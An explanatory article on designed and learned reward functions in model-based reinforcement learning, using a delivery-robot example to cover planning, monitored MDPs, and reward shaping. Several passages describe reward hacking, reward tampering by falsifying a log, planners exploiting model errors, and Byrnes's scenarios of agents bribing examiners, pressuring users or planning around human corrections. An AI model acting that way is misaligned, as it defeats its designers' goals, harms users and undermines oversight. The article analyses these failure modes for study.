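# Designed and learned reward functions in model-based reinforcement learning

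## How a model-based agent uses a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent is trained to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A model-based agent also has a model that predicts what its actions will lead to, so it can try out a course of action before taking it. It ranks the predicted outcomes with a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to a state and an action.

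Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, the actions and how one state leads to another, while the task designer has to supply the reward. The designer can write it as a formula or as code, which makes it a designed reward, or fit it to data such as recorded rewards, demonstrations or human judgements, which makes it a learned reward. Both kinds of function play the same role inside the agent, and that role limits the form they can take.

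### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, p(s_0), \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward function $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward for that step. The distribution $p(s_0)$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

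The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over a course of action:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}.$$

A reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 7.29 to the return if $\gamma = 0.9$, or the full 10 if $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of +10 for handing over a parcel and −1 for every step, without discounting. The short route to the customer takes 4 steps, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6, but the robot knocks over a vase on the way. The long route takes 6 steps, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4, and avoids the vase. The reward function has terms for the parcel and time but none for the vase, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. This is not a malfunction, since the short route has the higher return.

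An agent rarely has the time to follow every course of action to its end, so it also needs an estimate of the return still to come. A value function provides one. In its common form, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. It obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a') \,\right].$$

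The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This lets an agent learn values from single steps, by moving each estimate towards the reward it just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. The robot's value is −1 + 10 = 9 when it is one step from the customer, and 7 when it is three steps away.

### One decision, step by step

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) describes line by line how a model-based agent makes a single decision. Work on robot control, such as *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), still builds on its method, TD-MPC.

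A network first encodes the current observation into a latent state $z$, a compressed internal description of the situation. The planner, the part of the agent that searches predicted futures, then draws a batch of candidate action sequences, each $H$ steps long. For each candidate the world model $d$ predicts the latent state that follows the first action, then the one that follows the second, and so on to the end. At every predicted step the agent computes a reward and adds it to a running total. After the last step it adds the value function's estimate of everything beyond. The score of a candidate is therefore

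$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H), \qquad z_{t+1} = d(z_t, a_t).$$

The planner keeps the candidate action sequences with the highest scores, moves its sampling distribution towards them and samples new ones. After a fixed number of rounds, it chooses one sequence and executes only the first action. Then it observes the real outcome and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

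The value term lets the planner account for rewards that come after the last step it simulates. If the delivery robot looks only 3 steps ahead, its step penalties total 3 on either route and it has delivered nothing. Without the value term, both plans score −3 and the planner cannot choose between them. Adding the values at that point, 9 on the short route and 7 on the long one, gives the correct scores of 6 and 4.

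A real planner with a short horizon and a distant target has the same problem. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead and never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it observe the world and replan after every step raised that only to 30%. Feedback corrects the planner's estimate of its current state but doesn't extend its horizon. Looking thirty steps ahead without feedback did somewhat better, at 36%, but took six times the rollout computation.

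A reward is a number for one step, such as the robot's −1, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. A reward model is a trained network that predicts the reward of states, including imagined ones, though Yu and colleagues and much of the literature use the term for any reward function, even a hand-written one. A value function estimates the total of all future rewards. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains the reward model and the value function as separate networks. The reward network is trained to match the recorded reward of a single step, and the value network is trained to match that reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

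### What planning demands of the reward function

The planner needs rewards for predicted states, most of which will never happen. If a reward depends on a real event, the agent has to predict that event before it can use the reward in planning. Suppose the robot receives +10 when the customer taps a screen. To compare routes, the agent needs a function that takes a predicted state and estimates whether the tap would follow. TD-MPC and the Dreamer agents therefore have a reward network alongside their world models. Moerland and colleagues consider the reward function technically part of the model, and usually the easier part to learn, since it adds only one number to the prediction.

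A hand-written formula can work if the predicted state exposes the quantities it uses, such as positions and speeds. A latent state is a list of unlabelled numbers, so a formula about vases has nothing in it to refer to. One solution is to specify the goal as an image. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a world model on recordings of observations and actions, without rewards. At test time, the system encodes an image of the goal into the same latent space and scores each plan by the distance between its predicted final state and the encoded goal.

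The reward function can also change while the world model stays the same. Moerland and colleagues trace this to a 1997 experiment in which Atkeson and Santamaria changed the reward function of a pendulum task after 100 trials and found that the model-based learner adapted much faster, with less new data. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, gives a general reason why this works, since there are many tasks but only one world, with one set of physical laws. In the delivery robot example, the geometry of the house does not depend on the penalty for breaking the vase. If the penalty is raised above 2, planning with the old world model and the new reward function should send the robot the long way round.

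"Should" is needed there because other parts of the agent may still depend on the old reward, as the value function certainly does. If the vase stands on the fourth step of the short route and the planner looks 3 steps ahead, its sum leaves out the new penalty but still includes the old value function's 9, and the vase breaks as before. The latent state may also depend on the old reward. Hansen and colleagues designed the TD-MPC model to represent only what helps to predict reward. This makes learning easier, but if the training reward doesn't involve a vase, little in the training would lead the model to represent vases. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, regard such dependence on the training task as a general weakness of learned latent models. In their design, the predicted reward depends only on a structured, symbolic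 part of the latent state, so a new reward function defined over the same symbols works without further experience, provided that someone has already put the relevant symbols in.

A model-free agent has no world model. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts a stored policy or value function, but it cannot predict what another action would have done in the same state. It needs rewards only for the states it actually visits, so a person pressing a button could in principle supply them. The delivery robot would also settle on the short route this way, but only after enough real trips, with real vases at risk. If the reward function changes, the agent has to relearn its values from experience. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared model-free methods with planning on recordings without reward labels. They found that model-free methods did better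 where good data were plentiful, while planning was ahead where data were scarce or the layout was new. Planning takes more computation at each decision, and a learned model introduces its own errors. TD-MPC combines the two approaches by planning over a short horizon and using a learned value function to estimate the rewards beyond it.

### Errors that planning finds

Suppose the robot's world model wrongly predicts that it can roll through a closed glass door and reach the customer in 2 steps. The imagined return is 8, higher than that of either real route, so the robot drives into the glass. The reward model could also be wrong. If it gives the +10 for leaving the parcel on a neighbour's doormat, also 2 steps away, that plan scores 8 too and the robot chooses it. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the agent has overestimated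 it. The more plans the planner compares, the more chances there are for an overestimate.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *World Models*. They trained a small controller for the video game Doom inside a learned model of the game, and it discovered a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever firing. The controller did no planning at decision time, but training inside a model can exploit the model's errors just as planning can. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) reports that in one of the generated versions of the game, controllers reached a perfect score most of the time and then did worse than random play in the real game.

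Newer models still have this problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested published world models by executing the planner's current best plan after every round of search. The planner scored plans only by their predicted distance to the goal. On a task called Wall, in which the agent must get through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted distance kept shrinking. The predicted distance also separated failing plans from working ones only about as well as a coin toss. With a score this simple, the failures can be attributed mainly to the model's predictions, and on Wall partly to faulty position labels in the training data.

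It is less clear how general this problem is. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and in two of those six it failed on none. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns, though on a single task, and says this is probably due to a short horizon and replanning at every step. Where the problem does occur, more search does not fix it. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) exploited a model that predicted a cube would stick to the robot's arm after a missed grasp. Retraining the model on the planner's failures helped, raising success on the harder version of the tasks from 66.6% to 84.8% with one world model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another.

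Reward models are subject to the same pressure, and they also become less accurate outside their training data. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reports that the prediction error of supervised reward models rose by 138% in unfamiliar domains.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts both kinds of error into one form. Write $J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $\mathcal{R}$. Two reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{R}'$ are hackable, in a definition the paper takes from Skalse and colleagues (2022), if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

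$$J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{R}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{R}'}(\pi).$$

The robot's written reward function ranks the short route above the long one, but its owner likes the vase and prefers the long route, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. The same condition defines model exploitation when it is applied to two world models with a fixed reward function.

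The paper proves that if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, two reward functions avoid such a reversal only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them assigns every policy the same value. It proves a similar result for world models. With a short, finite list of policies, a designer can, under mild conditions, find a simplified reward function that avoids such reversals, but the same conditions don't guarantee a simplified world model that does. The theorems address whether a reversal exists, but not how bad it is or whether a given planner will find it.

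Reward hacking usually means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designer did not want, as the robot does when it takes the short route. Reward tampering means changing the reward function, or the information it receives, instead of doing the task. For example, if the reward function read the robot's own log, the robot could spend one step marking the parcel as delivered and collect a return of 9 without moving.

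## Why the world rarely supplies reward values

A person chose the delivery robot's rewards of +10 for a delivery and −1 for each step, and so decided that a delivery was worth ten steps. Reinforcement learning textbooks would still describe these rewards as coming from the environment.

Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, distinguishes the question of how to maximise a given reward, which most of the field studies, from the "reward problem" of where that reward comes from and who designs it. Researchers often conflate the two. Mathewson points out that Sutton and Barto, in the standard textbook, describe the reward as coming from the environment and also call its design a critical part of any application.

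### Who writes the reward in games

In Go, the reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Even here, people had to choose a set of rules, because different sets give different results in rare cases. AlphaGo's developers used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the reward is part of the program and grows with the time the pole stays up.

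Designing rewards for larger games took more work. For the battle game Dota 2, OpenAI used a weighted sum of many signals. Dota experts chose the signals and weights based partly on their own opinion of what mattered and partly on results. When the team rewarded the agent only for winning and penalised it only for losing, training was about ten times slower. Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo received a reward for progress around the track and penalties for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. The agent learned to stay behind fast opponents, where it could earn the progress reward without risking a collision, so the developers added a reward for overtaking.

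Mathewson concludes that people have defined the reward in every reinforcement learning environment the author knows of, and invites counterexamples. The four cases do show that the environment in the textbook picture has a designer. They are weaker evidence that rewards *must* come from people, because all four are programs people wrote, where a human-written reward is to be expected. They also make designing a reward look easier than it is in settings such as a house, where there is no exact record of what happened to the vase. A game's program already holds the score, the positions and the winner, so the designer can write a formula using exact quantities.

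Knowing that a suitable reward function exists does not help much either. Mathewson notes that even if some reward function represents every goal, finding it may be intractable, and its rewards may be so rare that the agent never reaches one.

### Rewards computed inside the agent

Mathewson draws on Singh, Lewis and Barto's 2009 paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and related research. In Mathewson's view, the environment only moves from one state to the next, sometimes in response to the agent, and the agent computes its own reward from what it observes. The agent cannot rewrite its reward function during its lifetime, because an outer process, such as evolution, has already built that function.

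This description fits a model-based agent fairly well. The delivery robot's cameras supply images, and its software contains the rule that assigns +10 to an image of a delivered parcel. The robot needs that rule in its software in order to plan.

Mathewson sees a practical trade-off. If the reward belongs to the environment, researchers can compare several agents against one standard. If each agent has its own reward, they lose that comparison, but whoever builds the environment no longer has to design a reward. Someone or something still has to select the reward function. Evolution selected ours by survival and reproduction, over a very long time. An engineer who imitates evolution has to specify what counts as fitness, which raises the same problem as specifying a reward.

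### What is missing outside games

A deployed robot may have no sensor for the outcome that matters. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) describes a plant-watering robot that could learn from soil-moisture readings, but a sensor for every plant may cost more than it is worth. The owner could judge the watering instead, but is sometimes away or busy.

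When people are present, they may not agree on how to weigh several aims. The customer wants the parcel soon and the robot's owner wants the vase intact, but nothing in the house determines how much delay the vase is worth. The better route depends on that value, since any penalty above 2 for breaking the vase favors the long route. People are also inconsistent from one day to the next, as Mathewson observes, so asking the same owner twice may produce two different reward functions.

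Rewards may also stop when the robot leaves the laboratory. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give this as one reason for dropping the assumption that an agent always observes its reward. A robot with a stored reward function can keep planning without new rewards, but it cannot discover errors in the function.

### The monitor

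Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) formalize these gaps in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a household robot spills water on the floor. The robot receives a negative reward if its owner is home, but no feedback for the same spill if the owner is out.

They keep the ordinary decision process for the environment and add a second one, the monitor, which controls what the agent observes of its reward. The monitor has its own states, such as a sensor that is on or off, and its own actions, such as pressing a button or asking for feedback. It also has its own reward, which is often a cost. At each step the environment generates a reward $r^e_t$, but the agent receives

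$$\hat r^{\,e}_t = \mathcal{M}(r^e_t,\, s^m_t,\, a^m_t),$$

where $s^m_t$ and $a^m_t$ are the monitor's state and the agent's monitor action. The result is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the agent observed no reward. The agent should still maximise

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,(r^e_t + r^m_t),$$

and this sum includes the rewards it never observes. The theory usually assumes a truthful monitor, one that either shows the real reward or hides it. A faulty sensor that reports wrong numbers falls outside that assumption.

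The monitor's next state can depend on what the agent does in the environment. For example, a robot can drive into a room with a camera or wait until its owner is back. An agent with a model of the monitor can therefore plan where and when to get feedback.

A hidden reward still counts toward the true return, so recording it as zero can make a worse route look better. Suppose the owner would charge the robot 5 for the vase but is out, and no sensor covers the step where the vase stands. The true return on the short route is 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, against 4 for the long one. If the software records the missing reward as zero, it omits both the charge for the vase and the ordinary penalty for that step. The short route then scores 10 − 3 + 0 = 7, which is higher than the long route's 4.

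Missing rewards differ from sparse rewards, where the agent observes every zero and each zero is the true reward. If an agent discards the steps with missing rewards, it learns nothing about what it does while nobody is watching. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report that either discarding these steps or filling in zeros can lead to poor policies, even when the agent uses neural networks.

### When the agent can never find out

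The problem is solvable if the agent can eventually observe every reward under some circumstances. With enough exploration, it can learn the best policy and then follow it without observing the rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues call the problem unsolvable if even one reward in the environment can never be observed.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling define the boundary slightly differently, by whether some policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot tell apart from the true one. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the only hidden reward lies on a 30-step detour, and no reward can exceed +10. Even at +10 the detour returns 10 − 29 + 10 = −9, so the robot can ignore it whatever the hidden value is. In the extreme case, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call hopeless, every policy is optimal under some reward function that fits the agent's observations. This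 happens, for example, when the agent never observes any reward.

Kazemipour and colleagues use a small example to ask what an agent should do in an unsolvable problem. The agent can go right to a snake, up to gold bars, or left. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. After enough attempts without an answer, it assumes there is a snake on the left and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

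This is the minimax rule. Take the real problem $M$ and collect all the problems that look identical to the agent, which differ only in the rewards it can never observe. Call $M_{\downarrow}$ the one in which each of those rewards has the lowest possible value, $r_{\min}$. The agent should follow the policy that is best there:

$$\pi^{*}_{\downarrow} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{M_{\downarrow}},$$

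where $V^{\pi}_{M_{\downarrow}}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that worst case. In a solvable problem nothing stays hidden, so the rule gives the ordinary optimal policy.

If the delivery robot's lowest possible reward for one step, $r_{\min}$, is −10, the short route scores 10 − 3 − 10 = −3, so the robot takes the long route and spares the vase. If the object on the floor is only a cushion, the robot wastes two steps on every delivery. Pessimism about unseen rewards also protects the vase only if a person has set $r_{\min}$ low enough to allow for such damage. With a minimum of −3 the routes tie at 4, and with −2 the robot takes the short one again.

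### Paying to look

Schulze and Evans (2018) and Krueger and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler case, active reinforcement learning, in which the agent can always observe the reward if it accepts a penalty for doing so. In monitor terms, the agent has one extra action, "ask", which always works. Parisi and colleagues wanted a more general framework because a real agent may need several actions to obtain feedback, may ask and get no answer, or may find that no answer exists.

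Suppose the delivery robot can learn the reward for the hidden step only by taking the short route, and that observing the reward subtracts 3 from the trip's return. If the object is a cushion, that trip returns 6 − 3 = 3, which is 1 less than the long route, but every later trip can use the short route and gain 2. If it is the vase, the trip returns 1 − 3 = −2, which is 6 less than the long route, and the vase is destroyed. Observing the reward may be worthwhile on average for a robot with many deliveries ahead, but its owner may not want to risk the vase.

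Ordinary exploration methods work badly when the agent can't always observe its reward. Many of them rely on optimism: the agent starts with a high estimate for anything untried and lowers it when the observed reward is smaller. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent receives a coin's reward whenever it collects the coin, but observes that reward only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. Without pressing the button, it never observes a reward that would lower either estimate. Both estimates stay high, so the agent keeps taking the small coin because it is closer. An optimistic agent never presses the button, because it expects the penalty and no benefit.

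Adding feedback elsewhere does not help. Replacing the zeros in the empty cells with penalties that grow with distance from the large coin makes almost every step informative, but the optimistic agent still takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner. The paper's method drops optimism and periodically sends the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least.

### Planning to observe rewards

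Kazemipour and colleagues build a model-based alternative on an older algorithm by Strehl and Littman (2008). The older algorithm estimates the rewards and the transitions from experience, then plans with a reward function that favours whatever the agent has seldom tried:

$$\tilde R(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average observed reward, $N$ is the number of tries and $\beta$ scales the bonus. With $\beta = 2$, the bonus is 2 after one try and 0.2 after a hundred.

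The new algorithm keeps separate estimates and bonuses for the environment's reward, the monitor's reward and the transitions. For the environment's reward, it counts only the tries on which the agent observed a value. If a reward stays hidden, its count never rises, its bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps returning forever. The algorithm therefore replaces every reward not yet observed with $r_{\min}$. This makes the agent avoid actions whose rewards it could have observed after a few more tries, so the algorithm adds separate episodes in which the agent's only aim is to observe new rewards.

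In these episodes, the planner uses an upper estimate of the chance that one more try will reveal the reward. After $n$ failures, the paper's formula works out as

$$1 - e^{-c/n},$$

where $c$ sets the level of confidence. With $c = 3$, this is 0.95 after one failure, about 0.1 after 30 and 0.01 after 300. The agent gradually loses interest in looking, and the pessimistic estimate takes over. In the practical version, the number of observing episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so they become rarer as training goes on.

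The authors prove that, with high probability, the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that number is at most

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{H\, n_A\, n_S}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^3},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the length of the longest episode. The new term is $\rho$, the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward. If a monitor works one time in twenty, the bound is twenty times larger than for one that always works.

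The main test is a grid called Bottleneck. The reward is 0.1 for a gold bar, 1 for a treasure chest and −10 for a snake, and some cells carry a reward of −10 that the agent can never observe. A button switches the monitor on, which subtracts 0.2 from the reward at each step. The algorithm learned to reach the chest while avoiding both the snake and the hidden cells, and to switch the monitor off if it started on. It did so even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. In that version, giving the agent a correct model of the monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by 30% on average. Across 48 benchmarks from earlier work, the algorithm beat the corridor paper's method on 43 and matched it on 5.

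These are good results in small worlds. The algorithm counts visits to individual states, which is impossible in a world with infinitely many states, and the authors tuned its settings by hand for each environment. The hidden cells in Bottleneck also hold the worst possible reward, so pessimism is correct there. If they had held high rewards, the experiment would have shown how much reward the algorithm loses by being pessimistic. The comparison on unsolvable problems also depends partly on starting values, since the authors note that the older method converges too if it starts with pessimistic ones.

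An agent can avoid the counting by learning a reward model. Mohammedalamen and Bowling train a neural network on the rewards the agent observes and use its predictions everywhere, including where the monitor shows nothing. Their plant-watering robot then behaved almost optimally in some settings that are formally unsolvable. This is possible because the formal definition treats each state as unrelated to every other, while a network can generalise from dry plants in watched rooms to dry plants in unwatched ones.

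The assumption can also be wrong. A robot that has driven over many rugs without penalty may treat a sleeping cat the same way. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation, and their remedy restores some of the minimax rule's caution. They train several reward models, draw $N$ of them and improve the policy against the average of the $k$ worst. When $k = N$, the agent uses the average of all the drawn models. Lowering $k$ relative to $N$ makes it more cautious where the models disagree.

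### A world full of signals

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) are much more optimistic about the supply of rewards. They argue that once an agent can act in the world and observe it widely, it will have plenty of signals to base a reward on. They list 23 examples, including sales, exam results, error rates and energy consumption. They call these rewards *grounded* because they measure the consequences of an action.

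They contrast this with an expert who rates an action before anyone knows its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings cannot find strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. People can still supply grounded rewards, for instance by reporting whether a cake tasted good rather than judging the recipe. Grounded signals also suit a model-based agent. A health assistant could use its world model to predict how recommending a gym would change a user's heart rate and sleep, and plan accordingly.

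Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing one fixed signal would not give users an agent they can direct. They propose a reward function in the form of a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with both the user and the environment and puts out a single number. In a simple version, it would be a weighted sum,

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i(u)\, x_{i,t},$$

with $x_{i,t}$ for the measured signals and $w_i(u)$ for weights that depend on the user's requests and feedback $u$. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user's satisfaction then serves to adjust the network. The agent maximises the measured signals at the lower level, and the upper level tunes the choice of signals to please the user, so a little human feedback could direct a great deal of learning.

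The delivery robot's network might at first reward delivery and speed, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. When the owner complains, the network adds a penalty of 3 for a loud crash. The short route now scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the robot takes the long one. The owner never has to write a formula about vases, but the network learns the penalty only after a vase breaks.

The proposal is a sketch of a few paragraphs with no algorithm or experiment. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents failed to move from simulations with one precise reward to the real world, where there are many rewards and they seem ill-defined. They expect users to correct a bad reward function step by step, as people adjust the goals they set for one another, but say this offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

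Byrnes (2025) replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal fails at its central task. Byrnes, who works on the safety of model-based reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents may well be the future of AI but objects to the rewards. If steps on a wearable tracker count towards fitness, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If the Spanish exam supplies the reward, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent can pressure the user into reporting more of it.

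Byrnes anticipates the defence that the upper level would correct all this. Byrnes replies that however cleverly the network chooses weights for a hundred signals, it won't help if every possible set of weights leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous. Byrnes calls the space of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit", but acknowledges that the proposal is vague enough that this reading may be wrong.

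How much this proves depends on the agent. The delivery robot can avoid its crash penalty by nudging the vase onto a rug, where it breaks quietly, and the short route then scores 6 again. A planner could find this option just by comparing enough futures. The owner can then add another signal, and Byrnes accepts that this cycle of training, watching and repairing works for today's agents. But Byrnes claims that it breaks down once an agent can foresee the repair and plan around it. This claim is part of Byrnes's wider case against rewards based on outward behaviour alone.

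Byrnes supports the premise that *every* combination is dangerous with examples and a challenge to propose a safe one, but does not prove it. The theorem on hackable reward functions partly supports the premise, because any combination of signals that differs from what the user wants will usually rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the theorem does not show that this error would be catastrophic. Still, the burden of proof is on Silver and Sutton, who claim that agents built this way might be steered reliably but do not show how the upper level would catch a bad reward in time.

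### Whether a measurement is already a reward

We can test the claim of abundance by changing the reward weights while holding the measurements fixed. Suppose a robot takes 4 steps and crashes once on the short route, and takes 6 steps without crashing on the long route. With a weight of −1 per step and 0 per crash, the short route scores higher by 2. If the crash weight changes to −3, the long route scores higher by 1. The measurements are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which route is better.

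A measurement doesn't determine whether reward should rise or fall with it. Silver and Sutton's list includes both cost, which an agent should usually reduce, and profit, which it should usually increase. An agent meant to slow global warming needs a reward that falls as carbon dioxide rises. A high heart rate may be good during exercise and bad at rest. Someone has to choose which signals count, in which direction, how heavily and over what period. For exam results, an examination board has already made these choices.

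Pain and hunger are the best counterexamples, because they push an animal towards some actions and away from others without anyone deciding that they should. Mathewson, following Singh, Lewis and Barto, attributes this to evolution, which built the reward function into the animal. A machine has no such reward function unless its makers give it one.

Silver and Sutton's own design reflects this, since the user states the goal and the network only selects signals to serve it. This puts them closer to Mathewson, who hopes to learn rewards from large collections of human judgements, than their talk of abundance suggests. Both want to get a lot from a modest amount of human guidance. Without that guidance, an agent could measure everything in the house and still face what Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a hopeless problem, because any route it might take is the best one under some reward function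 consistent with all its data.

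## Writing the reward function by hand

Many reinforcement learning researchers have never had to write a reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most research reports results on established benchmarks, which already include a reward function. Textbooks offer little help to designers with a new task. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that Sutton and Barto's textbook has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when nobody has supplied a measure of success.

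A careful designer begins by stating the outcome that matters and choosing attributes that measure it. Before giving each attribute a weight, the designer works out which trade-offs the weights imply. The designer adds rewards for intermediate progress last, and only if the agent learns too slowly without them.

### Outcomes, attributes and weights

Knox and colleagues condense the textbooks' main advice to one rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". For the delivery robot, the desired outcome is that the customer gets the parcel soon and the house is otherwise unchanged. A reward for keeping to the middle of the corridor would instead specify a method, and it would be wrong whenever a box was in the way.

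Even a simple outcome can be hard to measure. Knox and colleagues tried defining a self-driving car's progress as the share of the route it has covered. By that measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though they would much prefer the one that cancels. Obeying the law is even harder to measure, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and prison sentences, which have no common unit. For comfort, a designer could survey passengers, but their answers would have some bias, so it may be better to record whether they book again.

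The weights then act as exchange rates. If the robot can refuse a trip and score 0, its current weights make it refuse every delivery that takes more than ten steps. An owner who finds this absurd can tell, before the robot moves, that the delivery weight is too low.

The same arithmetic works for risks. Suppose the robot breaks the vase on a short trip with probability $q$, and the designer sets a penalty of $c$ for a broken vase. The short route then has an expected return of $6 - qc$, against 4 for the long one, so the robot prefers the short route whenever $q$ is below $2/c$. A penalty of 3 is enough to make the robot avoid certain breakage, but the robot would still accept a 60% chance of breaking the vase. If the owner will tolerate a chance of only 1 in 100, the penalty has to be 200.

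Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that the designer can add them without separate weights. Published figures make this easier for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death on a trip would cost $11.60. But a sum can still be the wrong form. If success means arriving without a collision, a weighted sum lets enough progress offset a crash.

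### Shaping that leaves the task unchanged

With these rewards, every step gives the robot a reward of −1 until it first reaches the customer's door by chance, so an untrained robot can't tell whether it is getting closer. The obvious remedy is reward shaping, for example a bonus of 3 for each step towards the door, but this bonus lets the robot collect reward forever without delivering the parcel. A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1, so the robot gains 1 every two steps by moving back and forth.

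In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed elsewhere, so it circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that rules out such loops. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

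$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem is that any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over a trip of $T$ steps. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These cancel, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

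If the designer gives the final state a potential of 0, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

If the robot's potential is minus its distance from the door, counted in steps along the shortest path, the potential starts at −4 and ends at 0, so both routes gain 4. The short route then returns 6 + 4 = 10 and the long one 4 + 4 = 8, so the short route still returns more. On the long route, the robot loses 1 by first stepping away from the door, then gains 1 on each of the five remaining steps. The plain bonus doesn't penalize stepping away. It gives the short route 6 + 12 = 18 and the long one 4 + 15 = 19, so the long route returns more even without any pacing. With the potential, the robot also gains nothing by pacing, because each step back loses what the step forward gained.

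In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) proves it from the Bellman equation. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for the original task produces the equation for the shaped task, with

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The same number is subtracted from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal.

Designers can easily overlook that every state in which a trip can end needs the same potential. Suppose the robot could also end a trip by parking one step from the door, and the designer left the potential there at −1. The robot would keep 3 points of shaping reward for a trip on which it delivered nothing.

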